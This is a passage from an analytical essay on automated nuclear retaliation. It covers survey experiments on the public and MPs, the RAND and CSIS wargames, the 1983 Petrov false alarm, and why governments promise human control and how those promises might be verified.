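According to the May 2025 preprint, everyone in the two public surveys read the ambiguous threat and then either the explicit or the automated one, so the test of explicit against automated threats compares different groups of respondents. The published version reports only this comparison in the main text and moves the ambiguous threat to an appendix. There were too few MPs to split into groups, so they read all three threats, with the explicit and automated ones in random order.

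### What the public thought

The first survey covered 800 British adults in September 2023. Those who read the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher, on average, than those who read the explicit one. If automation made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Automation also raised the share who "strongly opposed" defying Putin from 10.9% to 20%. Overall support for defying him varied much less, between 42% and 47%, so part of the effect was probably to make existing opponents more emphatic.

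Explicitly mentioning nuclear weapons also made the threat more believable. After the ambiguous warning, 35% of respondents thought a nuclear strike more likely than not if NATO attacked, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Support for using missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia fell from 54% after the ambiguous warning to 45% after the explicit threat.

For the second survey, in February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz recruited about 1,060 people. They removed the sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might well have an override. They also cut the matching sentence about Putin from the explicit version. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible. They were again less willing to defy it, but this time the difference could have been due to chance.

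In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for the online magazine War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) put the gain in credibility among the public at "over 13 percentage points" and call the effects "meaningful but modest". That figure may come from the second survey, since the article refers to a sample of more than 1,000 citizens.

### What members of Parliament thought

The polling company YouGov surveyed 117 MPs using the softened text in October 2024. The sample was close to the full House of Commons, with 67% Labour members compared with 61% in the House. The preprint gives the averages.

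| Question | Ambiguous | Explicit | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to attacking (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use if NATO does not attack | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation raised the MPs' estimate of nuclear use by about half a point, which is indistinguishable from zero. The gap of about four points between the ambiguous and explicit threats was statistically significant, so the survey would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the public's 12 points. The softened wording can't explain the lack of an effect among MPs, because the public read the same wording and still found the automated threat more credible.

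Yet support among the MPs for defying Putin was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated, a net change of about ten people in a sample of 117. The published version gives a probability of about 2% that luck alone would produce such a gap, but the MPs answered three main questions, and a simple correction for this raises the figure to about 6%. Average opposition on the seven-point scale also rose by only 0.18, less than half as much as when Putin made his ambiguous threat explicit. The finding could be real, but it should be repeated in a second survey of politicians before anyone relies on it.

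### Backing down without believing more

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for why MPs might yield to an automated threat without finding it more believable. One is that the MPs were less sure of their estimates. An MP might put the chance of a nuclear strike at 39% in both cases, but think the true figure is between 30% and 50% with Putin in charge and anywhere from 5% to 80% with a computer, because nobody can bargain with the computer or has seen one in this role before. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the MPs' choice to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent because the possible loss from not believing is infinite.

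This explanation works only if the MPs dislike uncertainty itself. Someone who considered only the average outcome would act the same at 39% whether the range was wide or narrow.

The other explanation is that an MP who abandons Estonia has to justify it to voters, and an unprecedented doomsday system is a better excuse than one more nuclear threat from Putin. If this is right, automation could help the state making the threat even if nobody found the threat more credible, because it would give the other side a more acceptable excuse for backing down. The survey tested neither explanation.

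Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs found the automated threat no more credible because they understand nuclear deterrence better than the public does, or have more faith in it. But they add that the average MP is far from a nuclear expert.

The 39% is surprisingly low. If a launch system is on and works as announced, it fires when NATO attacks, so the chance of nuclear use should be close to 100%. The MPs had read that the system was on, so they must have expected it to fail, assumed that Putin could still stop it, or rejected the premise.

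### Whether obeying would be safer

A threat gives its target a reason to obey only if obeying is safer than defying. In the first survey, automation raised the public's estimate of the chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO attacked, but it also raised their estimate of the chance of accidental use by more than 13 points even if NATO stayed out. Automation made the situation look more dangerous, but it hardly changed how much danger NATO seemed to add by attacking.

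The MPs' average estimates show a similar pattern. Attacking added about 12 percentage points of risk with Putin in charge (38.5 minus 26.3) and about 11 with the computer in charge (39.1 minus 28.2). These differences are rough, because an estimated 26% chance of an accidental nuclear launch is very high, and people often give middling percentages for events they know little about.

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident could push the target to back down. That makes sense if backing down would end the crisis and get the system switched off sooner. But the question about accidents was about a case in which NATO had not crossed Putin's line, and the public still thought the automated system was more dangerous than human control.

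A government that expects the machine to fire by mistake might also try to disable it. Wargames that Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran with military officers, officials and academics provide some evidence for this. Schwartz and Horowitz report in their preprint that many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack, so an automated threat could provoke the strike it was meant to prevent.

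### What the confirmation leaves out

The sentence about intelligence agencies removes the hardest practical problem for a state making the threat, which is proving that the system exists and is switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz included it deliberately so they could compare strong forms of both threats, and they left doubt about the system to later research.

In a real crisis, doubt about whether Putin's announcement was true would probably shrink the effect. If people gave it a 25% chance of being true and otherwise treated it as an ordinary nuclear threat, the public's gain of 12.3 points would fall to about 3. There was no measurable gain among the MPs.

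Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge the difficulty of proving that a threat is automated, and add that if automation helps in a crisis, states have a reason to bluff about it. But a threatener could stage a test or stake its reputation on a public statement, and spies or intercepted messages might confirm the claim. An autocrat who distrusts his generals or is losing a war would be more believable than a secure leader with little at stake. Schwartz and Horowitz think that even a modest chance that the system is real could make a target more cautious. That is plausible, but the surveys did not measure it.

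The surveys show at most that a leader in Moscow might have an incentive to automate retaliation. He would act on it only if he expected roughly the reaction that the surveys found, thought that reaction worth the risk of an accidental nuclear war, and trusted the engineers. The results also come from only one country, which has its own nuclear weapons and has heard many Russian threats that Putin did not carry out.

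There is less evidence about the side making the threat. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a RAND dissertation, included a survey of Russian public opinion and found that robotic technology had no significant effect on support for a proposed military intervention. The survey was not about nuclear weapons.

### Costs to the threatener

In the first public survey, explicit nuclear threats had drawbacks for Russia. Compared with the ambiguous warning, they made respondents see Russia as more threatening. They also made respondents more willing to raise defense spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automating the threat did not measurably increase any of these effects. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, fear of Russia was already high and support for disarmament already low, which left little room for a further change.

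The drawbacks of automation depend on what a leader would do otherwise. In the preprint, Schwartz and Horowitz noted that leaders often avoid explicit threats, so the realistic alternative to an automated threat may be an ambiguous one. Compared with an ambiguous threat, automation appears to have greater drawbacks than it does in the published article. But a rival's new weapons take years to arrive, and a leader in the middle of a crisis might discount them.

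The rival might also automate. In a Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025, support for building AI-enabled weapons rose to 53% when respondents were asked to suppose another country was developing them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). The question was not about nuclear launch systems, but the result fits Herman Kahn's guess that if Washington built a doomsday machine, Moscow would hurry to build its own.

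A leader who threatens an enemy with an unpredictable automated weapon may also frighten his own citizens. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment on Americans, found that attitudes to autonomous weapons depend significantly on how error-prone people believe the weapons are compared with those that humans operate.

### RAND's wargame with "thinking machines"

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND examined both sides of a crisis in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Their wargame set China against the United States and its allies in a future East Asia where all the forces had many autonomous conventional weapons. During the conflict, players put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve and commitment. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that people automate in order to be believed, although the players faced no real consequences.

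The signal seems to have achieved little. According to an account of the game by Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, Japan and the United States held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands and set their warships' missile defenses to be fully autonomous. The Chinese players only watched. A missile defense that fires by itself threatens only somebody who shoots first, so they had little to react to. They later attacked those fleets anyway.

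The events leading to that attack began when China, on the advice of its AI, sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players did not understand why. When the blockade failed, China used submarines and drones to keep Japanese ships in port and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft. The allies then sank a Chinese submarine with people aboard, causing the first deaths in the game. China answered with a full-scale missile attack, the allied fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory.

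China left many decisions to AI, more than the allies did, and ended up with the initiative, but not because the allies believed that an automatic response was coming. They withdrew after missiles had hit their ships. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation attributes the escalation partly to confusion about what China's AI was trying to do and partly to how easy it felt to attack machines. RAND reports that the speed of the autonomous systems also led to unintended escalation. Because this was a single game, we can't tell how much of this came from the machines and how much from the particular players.

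### A game about not knowing

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled but less relevant game. In early 2023, researchers at the Washington think tank gathered 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players advised Green, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange, was in a dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. The organizers had scripted Purple's moves so that the crisis always got worse. They randomly assigned the players to two groups and told only one group how advanced Purple's AI was.

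In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24. The two groups' strategies did not differ significantly, and more than 60% of the players in each group combined several kinds of response, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. With about 15 people in a group, a difference of 30 percentage points could easily have failed to reach significance. In discussion, the players who didn't know about Purple's AI were more eager to talk to Purple and find out about it. The game varied what players knew about AI across Purple's whole government, and did not present them with a machine that would launch by itself.

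The game was most relevant to automated retaliation when the fighting began and players had to choose which parts of Purple's military network to attack. CSIS concluded that states will need to avoid blinding an enemy so thoroughly that they set off a "dead hand". Suspicion that a state has such a system could therefore protect its radars and communications, even if the state never announced the system. This benefit would be narrower than the one Putin wants in the Estonia scenario, because the enemy would still fight but choose its targets more carefully.

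### Where the experiments agree

People with relevant experience seem less persuaded by automated threats than the public is. The MPs did not find the automated threat more credible, the CSIS players did not noticeably change their strategy, and the Chinese team in the RAND game watched without intervening while its opponents automated their defenses. The three groups faced very different situations, so the pattern is loose, but none of them offers much evidence that officials would find a machine's threat far more believable than a leader's.

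There is wider agreement that automation raises the risk of unwanted escalation. The British public thought so, and it happened in the RAND game. Schwartz and Horowitz also cite a survey of 85 experts from around the world, a large majority of whom expected technologies like AI to make inadvertent nuclear escalation more likely. The MPs' estimates of accident risk, however, did not differ significantly between the two kinds of threat, perhaps because they assumed that a government would test such a system thoroughly before turning it on.

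The RAND game also suggested that weapons with people aboard may deter better than unmanned ones. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats*, a theoretical article, similarly predicts that autonomous weapons will have little effect on crises between states of roughly equal strength, because a convincing signal will still have to put soldiers or civilians at risk. It argues that a strong state facing a much weaker opponent could use such weapons to send a credible signal without that risk. Neither source deals with automated nuclear launch, where the danger to civilians would be enormous whether or not any soldiers were nearby.

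Newer wargames have mostly tested questions other than whether automated threats are believed. In November 2025, organizers had NATO defense attachés play through an Arctic crisis against an AI opponent to test whether it could convincingly imitate a state, according to the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026). *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compares 107 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Games like these can show how a model behaves, but a model's reaction to an automated threat would be poor evidence of how a prime minister would react. An article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that wargame data are fundamentally human, because players bring their careers, cultures and tolerance for risk to the game.

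In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz urged NATO countries to wargame their response to an automated nuclear threat. Such a game could give players Putin's announcement, incomplete intelligence and a few hours to decide whether the automated system was real, conditions the surveys left out.

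## Why governments promise human control, and how far the promises can be trusted

The nuclear powers most likely promise human control because they had little to gain from automating launch and much to fear from it, so they gave up almost nothing by making the promise. For the same reason, the promise is weak evidence of what their command systems can do. None of the three largest nuclear powers has clearly told an adversary that a machine will retaliate without a human decision. This is more informative than the promise, because a state that wanted adversaries to believe such a threat would have to tell them about it.

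### What each explanation would lead us to expect

| Possible reason for the promise | What we should see if it matters |
|---|---|
| Adversaries already believe in retaliation for a massive attack | States with secure forces promise most readily |
| Leaders want to keep the choice | They avoid anything that binds them, including strict promises |
| False alarms make automation dangerous | Designers add delays, checks and ways to stop |
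| Officers and lawyers want an accountable person | The texts mention responsibility, and officers defend them |
| Allies and publics would recoil | Proposals to automate meet protest |
| The promise costs little, because nobody planned to automate | Governments promise what they already do and keep their options where automation is useful |

Secure nuclear forces seem to make it easier to promise human control. The United States, Britain and France all keep missile submarines at sea, and they made the fullest promise. China, which is still building a force that could survive an American first strike, accepted only the ten words from Lima. North Korea, by far the weakest of these states, wrote an automatic strike into law. Russia fits the pattern less well. It has a large arsenal and missile submarines, but it kept Perimeter and promises human control only in broad terms. With so few countries,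 it is also hard to separate the effect of secure forces from that of other differences, since the three Western states are allies and democracies too.

There is good evidence that leaders want to decide for themselves whether to retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz describe political leaders as "often loath to cede personal control" over crucial decisions. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders might not have retaliated for a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, because they would presumably have taken it for an accident. A machine with a simple trigger would have taken that option away. But the preference for personal control has limits. Eisenhower gave some of his control to officers when he feared he might be unable to respond in time.

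The promises may be loose partly because leaders who want to keep their options open would also dislike a treaty with exact definitions. Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI center, told a conference in 2019 that he did not like the term "arms control" for AI and preferred to start with international norms, according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019).

Officers have said openly that they want a person involved. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber and liked "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions. He was talking about delivering the weapons, not deciding to use them. The Chinese and Russian texts both mention responsibility. Somebody has to answer for a launch, and a court can't try a program. That person could be the leader who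 switched the system on, though, so accountability alone doesn't require a human decision at the time of the attack. What role lawyers play is mostly a guess.

The evidence about allies and publics is thinner. Lowther, who co-wrote the 2019 proposal for an American "dead hand", admitted in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019) that the response was "mostly critical", but the critics were mainly other specialists. British respondents in the Estonia survey did think an automated system more likely to cause an accident, which suggests that a government would have trouble winning public support for one.

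The wording best fits the explanation that governments gave up little by promising human control. They promised to "maintain" it or described it as existing policy. Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found launch by algorithm "relatively easy to disavow", though they have made no formal commitment to renounce it. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon's use of AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

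Governments have been less willing to limit AI where it is useful. The Lima sentence does not cover warning, where Congress welcomed AI. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command called AI "integral" to its mission of analyzing large streams of data, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). If the promise required so little, China's resistance to nuclear talks in the months before Lima is a little odd. Perhaps China saw that a promise could be useful in a negotiation even if it gave up nothing militarily by making it.

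Governments were willing to promise human control because the promise required them to give up little. They had no plans to automate retaliation, probably in large part because of false alarms.

### The false alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more within minutes. The data came from a satellite in the Oko early warning network, which had formally entered service only nine months earlier. A siren sounded in the command center, and a red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike". *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports that the computer gave its warning the highest level of confidence.

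The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to decide what to tell his superiors. His crew found nothing wrong with the equipment or software, but the satellite picture showed no missiles. (Ryabikhin says the designers eliminated the visual channel, so either they did so later or the accounts conflict.) Petrov put the odds of a real attack at about 50/50, had what he later called "a funny feeling in my gut", and reported a false alarm.

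He also had reasons, which Podvig lists. A surprise attack seemed unlikely, even in a very tense autumn. If the United States did attack, it would hardly begin with a handful of missiles. The system was also new and not very reliable. A commission later found that its software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

Podvig considers the danger in 1983 "somewhat exaggerated", although many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Petrov did not control any missiles. The alarm had apparently gone automatically to the General Staff, which received such alarms fairly regularly, and there is no evidence that anyone there was about to act on it. At worst, the leadership would have sent the preliminary command, which does not launch any missiles. The Council on Foreign Relations writes that Cold War computer errors "almost triggered nuclear war". For 1983, Podvig is more convincing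 because he traces the steps that remained between the alarm and a launch.

People caught other Soviet errors. In January 1978 the commander of a radar unit in the Far East, while showing a visiting party official how the system worked, ran training data on the live computer. Command centers up to the General Staff saw what looked like a missile attack from China. The army's command center called off the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In the mid-1970s a malfunction had sent about thirty missile command centers an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the rest recognized the order as a mistake.

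During the 1983 alarm, a machine that fired on warning alone would have launched, unless its programmers had told it to ignore small attacks, but one that waited for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter does, would not have. The alarm is therefore a strong argument against automating launch on warning, but a much weaker one against automating retaliation after an attack has landed.

Engineers could also program some of Petrov's reasoning. For example, the machine could ignore any attack with fewer than 50 missiles, although an enemy who learned of the rule could fire 49. Engineers would find it harder to program the general suspicion that led nearly thirty command centers to ignore an order that came through the proper channels.

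### A small yearly risk over 30 years

Suppose an automated system has a 0.1% chance of launching by mistake in any given year. Its chance of going 30 years without a mistaken launch is 0.999 to the 30th power, or about 97%, which leaves about a 3% chance of starting a nuclear war by accident. If a rival builds an equally reliable system, the chance that at least one of them launches by mistake over those 30 years is about 6%.

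This assumes that the system is always on. A government could switch it on only in crises, leaving fewer days on which it could fail. But failure may be more likely on those days, because radars would be tracking unusual activity and communications might be failing for reasons other than an attack.

The government would have to weigh the risk of an accident against the attacks the machine would deter. If the chance of a nuclear attack is 0.02% a year without the machine, even a machine that deterred every attack would remove only 0.02 percentage points of risk a year, while accidents would add 0.1. The machine would remove less risk where adversaries already believe in retaliation. Automating makes sense only if the government thinks an attack is much more likely, or the software much more reliable, than in this example.

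Engineers could not establish the 0.1% by testing, because they would need about 3,000 years of operation without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher. They would have to rely on simulations, which cover only the situations somebody thought to include. In 2007, for example, eight American F-22 fighters lost their navigation and some of their communications when they crossed the international date line. Soviet designers set a far stricter standard. Podvig reports that they wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, and people still made the launch decision in the system they were designing.

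### Which states would be most tempted

A government that expects to lose most of its weapons in a first strike might accept more risk. Horowitz and colleagues argue that the less secure a state feels about its ability to retaliate, the more attractive automation will look, while a secure state like the United States will see little reason to automate. They suggest that a regime that fears a coup might also automate, so that a few trusted people control the weapons. A government facing a stronger conventional enemy might do so to make everyone unsure what would trigger a nuclear launch, and so discourage even limited attacks. Schwartz and Horowitz add that AI may speed up conventional war, making a weaker state fear that it will lose before it can respond.

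North Korea, with its fear of decapitation and its weaker conventional forces, fits nearly all of this. China fits in part. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, whereas American officials worry more about a false alarm. An automatic system would better address the Chinese worry, but so far China seems to be responding by improving its warning systems and adding missiles. Russia has weaker conventional forces than NATO, but there is little doubt that it could retaliate.

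States with strong reasons to automate retaliation don't always do it. The Soviet Union expected to launch very few missiles after a full American attack, so few large nuclear powers can have had a better reason to automate, but its high command apparently refused. North Korea, as far as anyone can tell, has relied on a standing order or delegation instead.

A state that automates retaliation to make its threats credible must also prove that it has done so. Horowitz and colleagues compare a state that can't prove it to a driver in the game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out the window. The driver can no longer swerve, and the other driver doesn't know it. This is worse than not automating at all, and it may be the best reason for a careful government not to automate for credibility.

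### The case for automation, and the reply

The few public advocates of automation mostly argue that leaders would have too little time to decide. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) estimated that a president might have six minutes at most, and proposed that the president choose the responses in advance. They conceded that AI's failures are "numerous" and named other solutions, including missiles moved by road and rail that could survive a first strike.

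Lowther and McGiffin wanted to convince adversaries that a surprise attack could not stop the United States from responding. They were not worried that a president who could respond might choose not to. So even the best-known argument for an American dead hand is mainly about the ability to retaliate, and a more survivable force would resolve their concern.

Shanahan said his immediate answer to the article was "No. We do not." He called nuclear command and control "the ultimate human decision" and also mentioned the immaturity of the technology. Only the second objection should weaken as AI improves. If it were the main one, officials should have become more open to the idea since 2019, because AI has improved enormously since then. But Shanahan has become more worried, and in September 2026 he said that developments over the previous year had "only exacerbated" the risks, according to the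 text of his remarks.

CSIS accepted that Lowther and McGiffin might be right that decision time is shrinking, but rejected their solution. A reply in War on the Rocks called autonomous nuclear command "a recipe for disaster" and argued that Lowther and McGiffin had also misjudged the threat.

### What a promise proves

A government with a secret automatic system would still have good reason to promise human control, so outsiders can't use the promise to distinguish it from an honest government. They also have no inspections to check whether the promise is kept. The principle of human control lacks "accountability mechanisms" too, as Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association points out.

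Even specialists sometimes read more into the texts than they contain. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites the Lima agreement as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in the "authorization or execution" of a launch. The Lima sentence covers only the decision to launch. If Washington assumes the broader commitment and Beijing the narrower one, each could accuse the other of breaking an agreement that both think they have kept.

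The promises still do some good. An official who opposes an automated system can cite them in an internal argument, and a government that breaks its promise risks embarrassment if a defector or a leak exposes the breach. The promises would do more good if breaches were easier to detect.

### When a person only approves

A government can technically keep its promise of human control and still leave the real decision to a machine. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft in two incidents. The crews had the final say over firing, according to Horowitz and colleagues, so by the usual definition there was a human in the loop both times. But Army researchers concluded that the crews had in effect "ceded" control to the machine.

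Flight simulator experiments found the same habit. Participants using a very good but imperfect automated system missed problems that it didn't flag, and tended to follow it when it was wrong, even when their training suggested that the plane was in danger. The habit is hard to break in early warning because there are almost no real attacks to learn from. No one has attacked the United States with missiles since 1950, so even a program that always reported "no attack" would have been right every day.

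A computer can also mislead leaders long before any launch decision. During the Cold War, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, built a program called VRYAN to compare American and Soviet strength and indicate when a preemptive nuclear strike would be necessary. Intelligence officers tended to supply reports that confirmed what their leaders already feared. Although people made all the decisions, the program turned these reports into numbers that gave leaders a false picture and made them more afraid.

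Petrov was in a better position than the Patriot crews because he had a second source of information, had good reasons to distrust the first, and could report his doubts. Horowitz and colleagues suggest one way to encourage such doubts. The Soviet screen could have displayed "flash", which is what the satellite had measured, instead of "launch", which was the computer's interpretation. The officer would have needed slightly longer to interpret "flash".

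Nominal approval also does little to make a threat credible, because an adversary who hears that a president must approve every launch still thinks the president might refuse. The state then takes on much of the machine's risk of error without seeming any more committed to retaliating.

### What silence can show

A state that automates retaliation to make its threats credible has to let its adversaries know, but a system built for another purpose can work in secret. If a government says nothing about automated retaliation, its silence should therefore be strong evidence that it hasn't automated to make its threats credible, but only weak evidence that it hasn't automated at all.

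Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose there is a 3% chance that a state has automated retaliation to make its threats credible, a 3% chance that it has done so for another reason, such as being able to retaliate after its leaders are killed, and a 94% chance that it has not automated. Suppose also that a state that automated for credibility stays silent about its system 10% of the time, while a state with another motive stays silent 70% of the time, because its system works even if it is secret. A state with no system has nothing to announce, so it always stays silent. If a state says nothing, the chance that it has automated for credibility falls from 3% to about 0.3%, while the chance that it has automated for another reason falls only to about 2.2%.

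The conclusion depends most on the 10%, the assumed chance that a state that wanted to be believed would stay publicly silent. If that chance were 50%, silence would lower the 3% only to about 1.5%. Such a state might stay publicly silent in three ways.

A government that automated retaliation might tell its adversary privately, to avoid frightening its own citizens and allies. Outsiders might not learn of such a message for decades. Enough time has passed to look for one from the Soviet Union, and neither Danilevich, the General Staff adviser, nor James Woolsey, the former CIA director, gave any sign of a private warning. There is no comparable evidence for today's governments, so this exception weakens the inference more for the present than for the Cold War.

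A state might also prefer to hint that it has automated retaliation. Russia has confirmed that Perimeter exists without explaining how it works, and Putin has talked about hundreds of missiles that nobody can stop. Ambiguity can deter, since hardly anyone doubts that Israel has nuclear weapons even though it has never confirmed it. But foreign governments could collect physical evidence about Israel's reactor, and launch software leaves almost none. Hints about software are also easy to make. A rumor gives a government most of the benefit without the need to build the machine or accept the 3% risk of an accident. Ambiguity therefore suggests that a state wants its adversary to wonder, but it is weak evidence of whether the machine exists.

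The most difficult exception is a plan to keep the system secret in peacetime and reveal it in a crisis. Oleg Belyakov, a Soviet party official, proposed this in 1985, but his superiors did not take it up. For such a plan to work, the state would also need to prepare the adversary to believe the announcement, perhaps through a visible test or a deliberate leak beforehand, and either would partly break the secrecy. Still, a government could have such a plan today without outsiders knowing.

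These exceptions weaken the inference but don't reverse it. The inference also doesn't apply to North Korea, which has announced an automatic rule, though it is unclear whether a machine is involved.

### Proposals to make human control checkable

Most proposals published in 2026 start from the complaint that the promises are too vague to check. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments need agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards".

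Schwartz and Horowitz want a multilateral ban on automated launch that each signatory would write into its domestic law. They admit that compliance would be extremely hard, if not impossible, to verify, but think that a formal commitment would give governments more to lose by cheating. Other states could also announce in advance that they would impose sanctions on a government caught building such a system. Outsiders could at least read the domestic laws. Those laws would constrain the government more in the United States, where Congress and the courts can challenge the executive, than in China or North Korea.

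Kimball also favors a binding agreement, and proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic blocks in command systems that would prevent actions by AI from leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak is close to the opposite of tying one's hands, because it automates the refusal to launch. He also wants governments to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. That could be his most useful idea, since a leader with hours to decide depends much less on a computer's recommendation than one with six minutes. Other states might be able to observe parts of this change, for example if a state stored its warheads away from its missiles.

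The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to carry out a fail-safe review that takes AI into account. Each government would search its own systems for faults that could lead to mistaken or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. This is probably the easiest proposal for a suspicious government to accept because it doesn't have to show its secrets to anyone, but other governments would have to take the results on trust.

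Verifying the software is much harder. Inspectors could watch a crew turn keys to confirm that a person can launch the missile, but they could not rule out another route to a launch, and a government could install different code after they left. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws lessons from nuclear arms control for verifying limits on AI in general. Two of them are that definitions are tedious but critical, and that experts should do the technical work before a political opening appears. Panda proposes an expert exchange on verification, which could begin without a treaty.

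Perry World House thinks the concern that AI changes too fast for any agreement to keep up is overstated, because militaries absorb new technology slowly. It adds that commercial AI developers already publish some of their standards and testing practices, which negotiators could refer to more easily than to a classified program. The center has started a project to find measures that both Washington and Beijing might accept. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* pairs an American and a Chinese perspective on what the two countries could do.

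In September, Shanahan said he hoped an upcoming meeting between Trump and Xi would begin to turn the Lima principle into concrete measures, but the Shenzhen declaration two months later did not mention AI.
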